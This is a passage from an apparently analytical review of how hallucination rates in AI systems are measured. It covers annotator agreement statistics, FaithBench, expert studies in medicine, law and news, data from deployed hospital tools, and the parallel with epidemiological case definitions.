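Agreement was also high in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition. Annotators listened to recordings of earnings calls and marked any words in the automatic transcripts that had no phonetic match in the audio. The recordings were difficult, and seven speech-recognition systems had transcribed them very differently, but the two annotators of each recording still reached a kappa of 0.87.

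In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a correct text beside a copy into which a language model had inserted one error. The annotators either classified the error as a wrong name, a wrong relation or an invented statement, or rejected the copy as unusable. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. The errors were easy to find but harder to classify, which probably lowered agreement. Grammatical mistakes in many of the Turkish and Hindi copies probably lowered it further in those languages.

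Agreement was lowest for generated images. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers judged whether posters, logos and other designs from four image generators had no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is interpreted like kappa, but it works with any number of raters and can treat "none" against "major" as a bigger disagreement than "none" against "minor".

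Individual designers called between 3% and 26% of images major failures. A study that hired only one of these designers could have published either figure. The instructions defined a major hallucination as anything unrelated to the request, and a minor one as something that differed from what the request intended but was still related to it. But a short request for a poster leaves most of the design open, so every generator has to add things nobody asked for.

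Zhu and colleagues attribute the spread to different personal thresholds rather than real disagreement about which failures are severe. They point out that the designers were split only between "none" and "minor" on more than half of the images, and only between "minor" and "major" on 5%. But neither figure includes images that one designer rated "major" and another rated "none", so the figures don't rule out disagreement about serious failures.

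| Study | What people judged | What they judged it against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore | Answers to factual questions | Verified answer and evidence | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Barański and colleagues | Speech transcripts | The recording | Kappa 0.87 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Short answers | Reference answer, then the web if needed | Kappa 0.81 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Texts with one inserted error | The original text | Kappa 0.74 to 0.83 |
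| Bao and colleagues, FaithBench | Summaries that detectors disagreed on | The source passage | Alpha 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Generated designs | The request | Alpha 0.14 and 0.17 |

Comparisons within a study suggest that agreement falls as the categories get finer. They are better evidence than comparisons between the studies in the table, because those studies differ in too many ways to show what causes agreement. In HalluTruthQA, the other dataset in the Arabic shared task, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. In *ClinHallu* (2026), two evaluators with medical backgrounds reached 0.92 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.82 to 0.86 on whether hallucinations had occurred at particular stages of the model's reasoning.

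Expertise does not seem to be enough to ensure high agreement. The designers had between 4 and 10 years of experience. Allaf and Ozcan cite a study that compared chatbots with a benchmark set by three orthodontists, whose agreement with one another had a kappa of only 0.49. Agreement tends to be high when annotators answer a yes-or-no question, have something definite to check the output against, and follow rules that settle borderline cases beforehand.

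### FaithBench

FaithBench lacks most of these advantages because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. They began with summaries from Vectara's old leaderboard, where many models had summarised the same passages. Some of the passages are traps, such as ones combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept only passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. They reasoned that programs can already find the obvious hallucinations, so people's time is better spent on the rest.

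Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, annotated the summaries. After a trial run, the team removed passages that required knowledge of European sports terms or that contained stray captions and advertisements. The version published in 2025 has 750 summaries of 75 passages. The 2024 preprint had 660 summaries, so their rates differ somewhat.

At least two annotators, and usually three, read each summary. They marked every doubtful passage, labelled it benign, questionable or unwanted, and wrote down their reasons. They often disagreed about when to call a passage questionable, which is unsurprising because using that label partly means predicting that other readers will disagree about the passage.

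Alpha was 0.75 when summaries were divided into consistent and unwanted, 0.68 when "benign" was added as a third category, and 0.58 when "questionable" was the third category and benign summaries counted as consistent. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their differences, and were encouraged to keep their own view if they were confident. Alpha in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, so the published figures presumably describe the labels after discussion. They cannot be compared directly with the 0.81 from Valjakka and colleagues, who calculated agreement before anyone had corrected a label.

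The table gives the published rates for five of the ten models, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| Average of ten models | 57% | 67% | 77% |

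Including the two grey labels raises the hallucination rate by about 20 percentage points on average, but by much more for some models than for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B have the same rate when only unwanted hallucinations count, but are 15 points apart when the grey labels count too. Each rate is based on 75 summaries and has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

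Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that any annotator had chosen, so the measured hallucination rate rises with the number of annotators. If three annotators each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound summary, this rule would flag 27% of sound summaries. A majority vote would flag only 3%.

Detectors did badly on FaithBench. For this test, Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as sound. The best detector, RAGAS, breaks a summary into separate statements and here used GPT-4o to check them. It reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. GPT-4o as a plain judge reached 56.2% with a short prompt and only 52.2% with a longer one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were summaries with unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent, so the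 grey labels were not the main difficulty.

The selection of cases explains part of these scores. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries cannot exceed 80%, however well they do on ordinary text. This limit does not apply to the reasoning model o1-mini, which was not used in the selection and still reached only 61.2%. Labeling errors may also explain part of the scores, since Tamber and colleagues noticed that some of FaithBench's annotations are wrong.

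### How kappa depends on prevalence

Even with the same task and instructions, kappa can change greatly with the share of hallucinations in the sample. Suppose two raters label 100 responses and agree on 90 of them. If each rater flags 50 responses as hallucinations, kappa is 0.80. If each flags only 7, kappa is about 0.23.

| | Each rater flags 50 | Each rater flags 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 2 |
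| Only the first flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 88 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

If two raters each flagged 7% of the responses at random, both would pass 0.93 × 0.93 of them and both would flag 0.07 × 0.07, so they would agree on 87% by chance. The actual raters agreed on 90%, which is 3 of the 13 points possible above chance. Kappa is therefore 3 / 13, or 0.23.

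In more extreme cases, kappa can be zero or negative. The two raters in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, agreed on 90.4% of the items. But each accepted 95% of the items, so they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance alone, and their kappa was −0.01. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0 for some sets in which one annotator gave every item the same label.

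Kappa can also be misleadingly high when a category is rare. In the orthodontic audit by Allaf and Ozcan, two coders labelled the same 50 responses and had a perfect kappa of 1.00 on three categories. But they had found only three responses with invented appliances, four with misattributed findings and six with invented protocols. If one coder had missed one of the three responses with invented appliances, kappa for that category would have fallen to 0.79. Zero disagreements in 50 responses is also compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 6%, which would mean a kappa of about 0.5 for a category this rare.

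Allaf and Ozcan warn that the three perfect scores don't show that the coding would be as reliable in a larger sample. The coders also judged whether a response to a question with an invented element lacked any hedging. This label applied to 54% of the 50 responses. The coders agreed on 44 of them, giving a kappa of 0.76. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa by only about 0.04, so the 0.76 is much better evidence of reliability than the perfect scores.

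Statisticians disagree about whether the effect of prevalence is a defect. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that the chance correction treats all ratings as if the raters had assigned them at random. Gwet's alternative, AC1, gives 0.89 for the raters in BanTMedQA. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

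The example with 7 flags partly supports Kraemer's side. Both raters report a hallucination rate of 7%, but they agree on only two of the 12 responses that at least one of them flagged. AC1 would be 0.89 here too, mostly because the raters agree about sound responses. That may reassure readers who need only the overall rate, but anyone who wants to test a detector on these labels should take the low kappa as a warning. Publishing the four counts would serve both groups. It will matter more as models improve, because kappa tends to fall when hallucinations get rarer, even if the annotators are just as careful.

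### Agreement and validity

High agreement shows that raters apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule measures what the benchmark is meant to measure. In the Eiffel Tower example, two annotators who follow the faithfulness rule will both flag "in 1889, in Paris". They agree perfectly, but both labels are wrong as judgements of factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues therefore recommend checking labels against those of people who apply the benchmark's intended criterion.

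The Arabic shared task has a version of this problem. HalluScore's annotators did not count hedged errors as hallucinations, but the guidelines Alansari and colleagues give for HalluTruthQA contain no such exception. Both datasets have a kappa above 0.9, yet the same hedged error could get a different label in each. Teams trained their detectors on a mixture of both. In one subtask, the winning system's detection score fell from 94 on mixed data to 77 on a test set taken only from HalluScore (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Alansari and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions, which is plausible, but the different labelling rules may also have contributed.

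*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) shows the difference between agreement and validity more clearly, in an experiment with judge models. Several AI agents worked together, and the original judge flagged an agent even if it had only reported another agent's false statement. Three new judges labelled 10,992 items, noting separately whether the agent mentioned the false statement and whether it asserted it. They agreed well with one another, with kappas of 0.78 on mentions and 0.76 on assertions. Each new judge's agreement with the original judge was fairly good on mentions, at 0.65 to 0.72, but only 0.36 to 0.41 on assertions. Comparing only the labels for mentions would have confirmed the original judge's labels, even though that judge was treating reported errors as hallucinations.

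People can also agree because they overlook the same errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) questions human labels for whole summaries by comparing them with checks of each sentence. Annotators who judge a summary by their overall impression may all pass one with a single unsupported sentence.

### Settling disagreements or reporting them

Most of these projects turned conflicting labels into one. Barański and colleagues had a third annotator decide, Abdaljalil and colleagues had the annotators discuss each case until they agreed, and for HalluTruthQA an expert in the subject settled disputed items. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two annotators labelled each item, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The team later applied Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model, which estimates the true labels and each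 annotator's reliability together, and then dropped several annotators.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) says the Dawid–Skene approach treats disagreement as a nuisance, and contrasts it with a 2022 position paper in which Plank argued that researchers should embrace variation in human labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) agrees with Plank. If some people find a request polite and others find it neutral, a majority vote hides a real difference between them, and a model trained on the result will be too certain. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature arguing that a single majority label can discard meaningful information.

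Which side is right depends on why the annotators disagree. Whether a summary gives the same date as the article is a matter of fact. If one annotator has overlooked the date, a second look will settle the question, and keeping both labels would preserve a mistake. The improvement between FaithBench's two rounds suggests that many disagreements are of this kind, although some annotators may have deferred to their colleagues. Disagreements about whether an inference goes too far, or whether an unrequested ornament on a poster is a hallucination, are more like the example of the polite request. An adjudicator can still choose a label in such cases, but another adjudicator might choose a different one.

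Sometimes a disagreement has no effect on the result. Allaf and Ozcan rated 53 responses with unsourced numbers and disagreed on five, publishing both verdicts without resolving the disagreements. In all five, one rater judged the number acceptable and the other judged it impossible to decide. They agreed on which nine responses contained a wrong number, so the count of clinical errors was the same for both raters.

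In other cases the effect is large, and a single adjudicated rate hides it. In the example where each rater flags 7 of 100 responses, the rate is 2% if both must flag a response and 12% if one flag is enough. An adjudicator who reviews only the disputed responses could reach any rate in that range. If each rater flags 50 and they still disagree on ten, the range is 45% to 55%. A publisher who adjudicates can still report the range, which matters most when hallucinations are rare.

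## Expert reviews and records from real use

Specialists can test a model on material from their own field and check its answers against records they know how to read. Organisations that run AI systems can examine what those systems wrote for real users. Both approaches are closer to everyday work than most benchmarks, but the rates they produce still range from about 1% to 88%.

### Medicine

Invented references are easy to check, because anyone can search for them. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) asked two chatbots about pink eye and found that 13% of ChatGPT's references and 7% of DeepSeek's were fake or inaccurate. Annotators searched for each title in PubMed, then in Google Scholar if PubMed didn't have it. The denominator was the number of references, so a false medical statement without a reference did not affect the rate.

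*Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies* uses a looser rule, counting a reference as hallucinated only if the work does not exist or if at least two of the title, first author and year are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 references, of which 5 do not exist and 10 are real but have the wrong year and no other errors. Its hallucination rate would be 5% under this rule, but 15% if every inaccurate reference counted.

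*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of published hallucination rates for summaries of medical text, from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), where a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 had no support in the transcript. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

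This rate looks small because it is measured per sentence. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each, so up to 42% of the notes could contain a hallucination. The share would be lower if some notes contained several.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 versions of the system, each tested on 25 consultations. One version, in which the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while another produced nine. Without the worst version, the overall rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length. The average does not describe any system that a doctor would use, because it includes versions that were later rejected. Asgari and colleagues had good reason to test those versions, since they worked at Tortus AI and were trying to improve the company's own system.

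The prompt had an even larger effect in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of reports on rehabilitation patients. Of 1,190 clinically relevant phrases, 9.0% were hallucinations. The rate was 1.4% with a section-based prompt and 6.3% with a single prompt. Based on the study's counts, the rate for the remaining phrases was about 19%. Another 19.7% of all phrases were classed separately as "deductions". Counting every deduction as unsupported would raise the overall rate for the same reports to 28.7%.

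Rates are much higher when a model has to make a diagnosis. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 67 difficult cases involving digestive symptoms. Each model answered every case four times, giving several possible diagnoses and the most likely one. Physicians counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any invented detail, such as a symptom or test that was not in the patient's record. By this definition, 685 of 1,876 responses (37%) were hallucinations. Rates ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

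The labels seem reliable, since two independent groups of physicians agreed on them with a kappa of 0.906. But the rates are less precise than they appear. Yang and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for Claude's rate by treating its 268 responses as independent. Because those responses cover only 67 cases, the true margin could be as large as 10 points.

Models often invented details to support a diagnosis, but the diagnosis was hardly more likely to be wrong when they did. Gemini 1.5 Pro hallucinated most often, yet it included a correct or helpful diagnosis more often than three of the other models. For a doctor who wants ideas about a puzzling case, the hallucination rate may matter less than the quality of the suggestions, but it matters a great deal if an invented test result ends up in the patient's notes.

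Hallucination rates were highest for radiology images. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images. Each model interpreted every image twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. Two radiologists recorded a hallucination if the model described a finding that was not in the image, or mistook the type of scan or the part of the body. They recorded hallucinations in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments (74.4%). Rates for individual models ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity.

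Two models refused to interpret one of the CT images, both with and without the patient's details. The study counted these four refusals as misidentifications, which it defines as hallucinations. AA-Omniscience would have graded them as not attempted. Four refusals barely affect the rate across 2,520 assessments, but the same rule could greatly inflate the rate of a model that refuses more often. The study also reports a rate of 83.5% for images without patient details, although the count beside it, 1,026 of 1,260, gives 81.4%.

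*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Two forensic pathologists checked reports that four models had written on 118 real deaths. They looked for six types of hallucination, including factual errors, self-contradiction and irrelevant output. The published rates of factual error run from 24.8% for OpenAI's o3 to 31.9% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o made factual errors in 27 cases, which is 22.9% of 118. The percentages for all four models would fit a denominator of about 85 cases instead of 118, and the article gives no reason for the difference. If the denominator is 118, the rates range from 18% to 23%.

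| Study | What counts | Unit | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Content the transcript does not support | Sentence | Two doctors, and a senior clinician for disputes | 1.47% |
| Hasnain and colleagues | Fake or inaccurate references | Reference | Annotators searching databases | 7% and 13% |
| Fu and colleagues | Factual errors only | Report | Two forensic pathologists | 24.8% to 31.9% |
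| Yang and colleagues | Details invented by the model | Response | Four physicians, and two more for disputes | 21.3% to 62.7% |
| von der Stück and colleagues | Invented findings, wrong scan type or wrong body part | Response | Two radiologists | 51.7% to 82.8% |

Most of the gap between the hallucination rates for the clinical notes and the difficult diagnoses could arise because the first was counted per sentence and the second per response. If each hallucinated sentence was in a different note, the rate per note would be 42%, higher than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found per response. If a few notes contained most of the hallucinations, the difference in units would explain much less of the gap, and the difficulty of the task would matter more.

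The radiology rates are higher than those for difficult diagnoses, probably because the models were worse at interpreting images than text and because the two studies tested mostly different models. The unit cannot explain the difference, since both studies count responses. Their definitions are also similar, and specialists graded the responses in both.

Other medical studies use definitions that would be hard to fit into the table. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts a recommendation as a hallucination if it conflicts with current clinical guidelines. Under this definition, a model that describes the patient's record accurately and invents nothing would still hallucinate if it recommended an outdated treatment.

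### Law

Two studies led by Stanford researchers are still widely quoted, although they tested models that are now several generations old. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases, such as who wrote the opinion. They compared the answers with court records and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

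*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools that search a legal database before answering. The researchers graded the answers to about 200 legal questions by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rates were 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

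The specialist tools explain only part of the gap between the two studies. Both studies tested GPT-4, and its hallucination rate was 58% in the first and 43% in the second, so the change of questions and grading lowered the same chatbot's rate by 15 percentage points. The fairer comparison is within the second study, between GPT-4's 43% and the specialist tools' 17% to 33%.

The denominator matters here too. The 17% rates for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are both shares of all questions, but Lexis+ AI answered far more of them. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. Of those it answered fully, it got more than 40% wrong.

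The legal conversations in HalluHard are a newer test. With web search, about a third of the cited claims failed the check for both models tested. The similarity to Westlaw's 33% does not show that legal AI has failed to improve, because HalluHard's figure is a share of claims rather than answers, and its rule for citations is strict.

### News and public information

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a large test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public media organisations, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and assessed the answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

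An answer could have a significant issue because it gave no source, left out context or presented an opinion as fact, so this figure is not a hallucination rate. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate, but it also includes outdated information.

The German broadcaster DW, which took part, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions and accuracy problems in 29%. At least 24% of the answers therefore had a significant issue but no accuracy problem. One assistant said Olaf Scholz was German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. This is a factual error by the journalists' standard, but Bang and colleagues might not count it as a hallucination, because they exclude outdated answers that agree with the training data.

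In a smaller BBC test in December 2024, 45 journalists assessed answers to 100 questions about the news. Tech Brew reports that 51% of the answers "contained errors", but The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* lists seven criteria for that test, including impartiality and context, so some of the 51% may have contained no false statement. The fall from 51% to 45% in the later test does not show that the assistants improved, because that test had different questions and covered many more organisations and languages.

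Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a repeated test in 2026. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality includes avoiding hallucination, and timeliness covers answers that were once true but are now out of date. Readers can therefore separate these two kinds of error, which the European study combined under accuracy.

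For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some models presented old information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

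The second of these errors is hard to classify because the rule given is true in England and becomes false only if the reader takes it to cover Scotland as well. The answer might pass if each claim is checked separately, but a fact-checker who asks whether it would mislead someone in Glasgow would fail it.

### Systems in use

All these studies used questions or cases that researchers had selected. Finding out what users receive requires examining the output of a system in real use.

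Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a tool that summarises patient records in a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. If the flags were spread at all evenly, most summaries contained several, although the headline could be read to mean that only one summary in eight contains a hallucination.

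The figure also depends heavily on the detector. Physicians checked it on five summaries with 295 pieces of content and agreed with it on all but nine (96.95%). If the detector was equally accurate on the other summaries, its errors could have moved the rate by at most about 3 percentage points in either direction. But five summaries are too few to show that it was, because patients' records vary a great deal and a detector that works on a short, simple record may fail on a long one.

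A hallucination rate also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, so it could have summarised those notes perfectly and still missed the most important fact in the record.

Stanford's hospitals built a similar system, ChatEHR, which lets doctors ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) examined a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries, and an automated method found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies in each.

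In this study, a hallucination is a statement that the record does not support, such as a procedure nobody documented, and an inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, such as a wrong laboratory value. Under most of the definitions described earlier, both would be hallucinations, which would raise the figure from 0.73 to 2.33 per summary. Comparing the 0.73 with another hospital's total would therefore understate ChatEHR's hallucination rate by a factor of more than three.

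These are averages per summary, so they cannot be compared with the 11.79% either. If ChatEHR's summaries had 60 pieces of content each, as the other tool's did, 2.33 errors would be a rate of about 4%. With 20 pieces each, the rate would be about 12%.

Developers can sample a much wider range of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. A judge model with web access marked 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's factual claims as wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. It flagged at least one major error in 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's.

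GPT-5-thinking's two rates are close partly because the rate per response includes only major errors. OpenAI also had people check some of the claims, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. Disagreement on the other 25% is large compared with a measured rate of 4.5%, although OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to catch errors that people had missed. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because the conversations are private.

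These are still among the few figures that reflect what people ask. They are well below the rates on HalluHard, whose questions are deliberately difficult. Because the models, graders and definitions also differ, the gap does not measure how much easier ordinary questions are.

### Counts without a denominator

Invented citations in court filings are probably the best-known examples of hallucination in real use. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and it listed several hundred by late 2025. These cases show that some lawyers file documents without checking them.

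Records of court filings with invented citations do not give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with the help of AI. A thousand filings with invented citations would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.1% of a million. Even then, the percentage would cover only filings with errors that the lawyer missed. A model's hallucination rate would also include the invented citations that lawyers caught and removed.

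The number of known incidents depends on three things:

Reported incidents = outputs × share with a hallucination × share of those that someone notices and reports

Suppose people produce a million documents with AI in one year, 1% contain a hallucination, and a tenth of those are reported, which makes 1,000 reports. The next year, people produce two million documents, the rate falls to 0.5%, and closer checking raises the share reported to three tenths. There would then be 3,000 reports, even though the models hallucinate half as often. A growing database of court cases could likewise reflect wider use, more suspicious judges or worse models, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

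Full Fact's earlier trial has the same limitation. Over five months, it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors. In one case, most of the models said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. The 39 errors would be a rate of 39% if there were 100 answers and less than 0.4% if there were 10,000. The trial may also have affected its own results, since some chatbots later corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles.

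Errors can also stay hidden when few users report them. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its responses, and roughly two thirds of their ratings are positive. Yet the automated check found two or more unsupported claims in half of the summaries. The ratings don't measure hallucination, because a doctor may reasonably approve of a useful summary with a wrong date in it, or may not notice the error.

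Counting corrections can give a misleading error rate. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial of AI-generated hospital summaries covering 100 admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated text than of the text by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated drafts. Measuring error by the residents' edits would have made the AI appear more accurate than the physicians.

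### Why one review did not combine the results

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews 21 sources that met its criteria, out of 2,051 records found by searching four databases for work published up to July 2026. It does not combine their results into a single, more precise estimate because the sources differ in design, model, healthcare setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination.

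Only five of the 21 sources were empirical studies, and averaging their main results would have made no sense because they measured different things. In a study of urology questions, a system with document search gave the better answer in 88.5% of comparisons. In a study of pharmacy cases, 75% of the models overlooked reasons not to prescribe a drug. Neither figure is a hallucination rate.

The review covers a small sample of the field, and its five empirical studies include none of the medical studies described above. Those medical studies would be no easier to combine. Adding the counts from Asgari and colleagues to those from Yang and colleagues gives 876 hallucinations in 14,875 units, or 5.9%, but this rate applies to neither note-taking nor diagnosis. It is low mainly because each note adds many sentences to the total number of units.

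Often there are no rates to combine. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had quantified hallucinations or errors. One of those two found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from carers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that 98% of 216 studies of medical summarisation did not mention any reporting standard.

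A shared definition makes comparison possible even between small studies. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a hospital in Japan, adopted the distinction between major and minor errors used by Asgari and colleagues. It classed 10 of 19 hallucinations (53%) as major, compared with 44% in the earlier study. The two percentages are comparable, but with only 19 cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

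Expert studies also go out of date quickly, because careful grading and publication take time. Fu and colleagues ran their tests in June 2025 and published the results in July 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5. The radiology study appeared in January 2026, but its researchers had used the models between December 2024 and March 2025. Such results can show what kinds of error to look for, but they are weak evidence of how often current models make them.

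The results of a single test may not hold for the same system a day later. When researchers had the seven-hospital tool generate summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Full Fact repeats its questions for this reason, and Yang and colleagues asked each of theirs four times. But other researchers often can't repeat a study based on real use because they don't have access to the patients' records or users' conversations.

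The organisation that runs the system can repeat the measurement itself. Shah and colleagues applied the same method to 447 summaries from July 2025, during ChatEHR's pilot, and to the 719 from after its wider release. Summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims in the first period and 2.33 in the second. The users had changed and perhaps their questions too, so the small fall does not prove that the system improved. But the definition, unit and grader stayed the same, so they can't account for the difference.

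## Case definitions: how epidemiology decides what counts

Shah and colleagues needed a consistent method only within Stanford's hospitals. Public health agencies need similar consistency across thousands of clinics and laboratories, so they use case definitions. *Lesson 1* of a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes a case definition as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has a particular disease. Epidemiologists write the definition before counting cases. If two counties use the same definition and report different rates, the difference is more likely to be real.

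### What a definition contains

Most definitions combine clinical criteria, such as a fever or a rash, with laboratory results. Some also have exposure criteria. CDC's first definition of SARS, in March 2003, required a fever, a respiratory symptom, and either close contact with a suspected case or travel to an affected area. CDC added laboratory criteria after researchers identified the virus.

A definition for a local outbreak usually adds limits of time, place and person. Nationally, a case of listeriosis is a compatible illness in which a laboratory has found the bacterium in blood or another normally sterile part of the body. During an outbreak in North Carolina, investigators counted only residents of Winston-Salem who fell ill between October 24, 2000 and January 4, 2001.

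CDC's *Lyme disease 2022* is a current national case definition for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The clinical criteria are a spreading rash at least 5 cm across, or certain joint, nerve or heart problems with no other known cause. Laboratory evidence is confirmatory if, for example, two different antibody tests in sequence support the diagnosis, and presumptive if the patient has one positive antibody test of a particular kind without the usual screening test. A case's classification also depends on where the patient lives.

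| Grade | States with many cases | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Presumptive laboratory evidence | Laboratory evidence without clinical information, or the rash without laboratory evidence |
| Probable | Confirmatory laboratory evidence | Compatible illness and presumptive laboratory evidence |
| Confirmed | Not used | Compatible illness and confirmatory laboratory evidence |

The left-hand column applies to 15 states and the District of Columbia, which have reported cases from laboratory evidence alone since 2022. Health departments in several of them had so many cases that they could no longer collect clinical details for each one, as Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*.

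CDC warns doctors not to use surveillance definitions to diagnose patients. In Connecticut, a patient with the typical rash but no positive test does not count as a case of Lyme disease, even if a doctor is confident enough to treat it. Conversely, a patient with an unrelated illness may count as a case because antibodies from an old infection can persist for years. CDC accepts such errors to have a rule that every health department in states like Connecticut can follow.

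Health departments reported 62,551 cases in 2022, compared with an average of 37,118 a year from 2017 to 2019. Kugeler and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the new method. The count rose from 144 to 5,052 in Massachusetts, which had previously used its own system, and fell by 19% in Pennsylvania. The new definition makes states easier to compare but prevents detailed comparison with earlier years.

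### Suspected, probable and confirmed

CDC's 1996 definition of measles shows how the grades work. Any illness with a fever and a rash was a suspected case. A probable case met a stricter clinical description, but had no informative test result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case either had laboratory confirmation or met the clinical description and had a link to another confirmed case. When a test result arrived, health officials could upgrade a suspected case to confirmed or remove it from the count.

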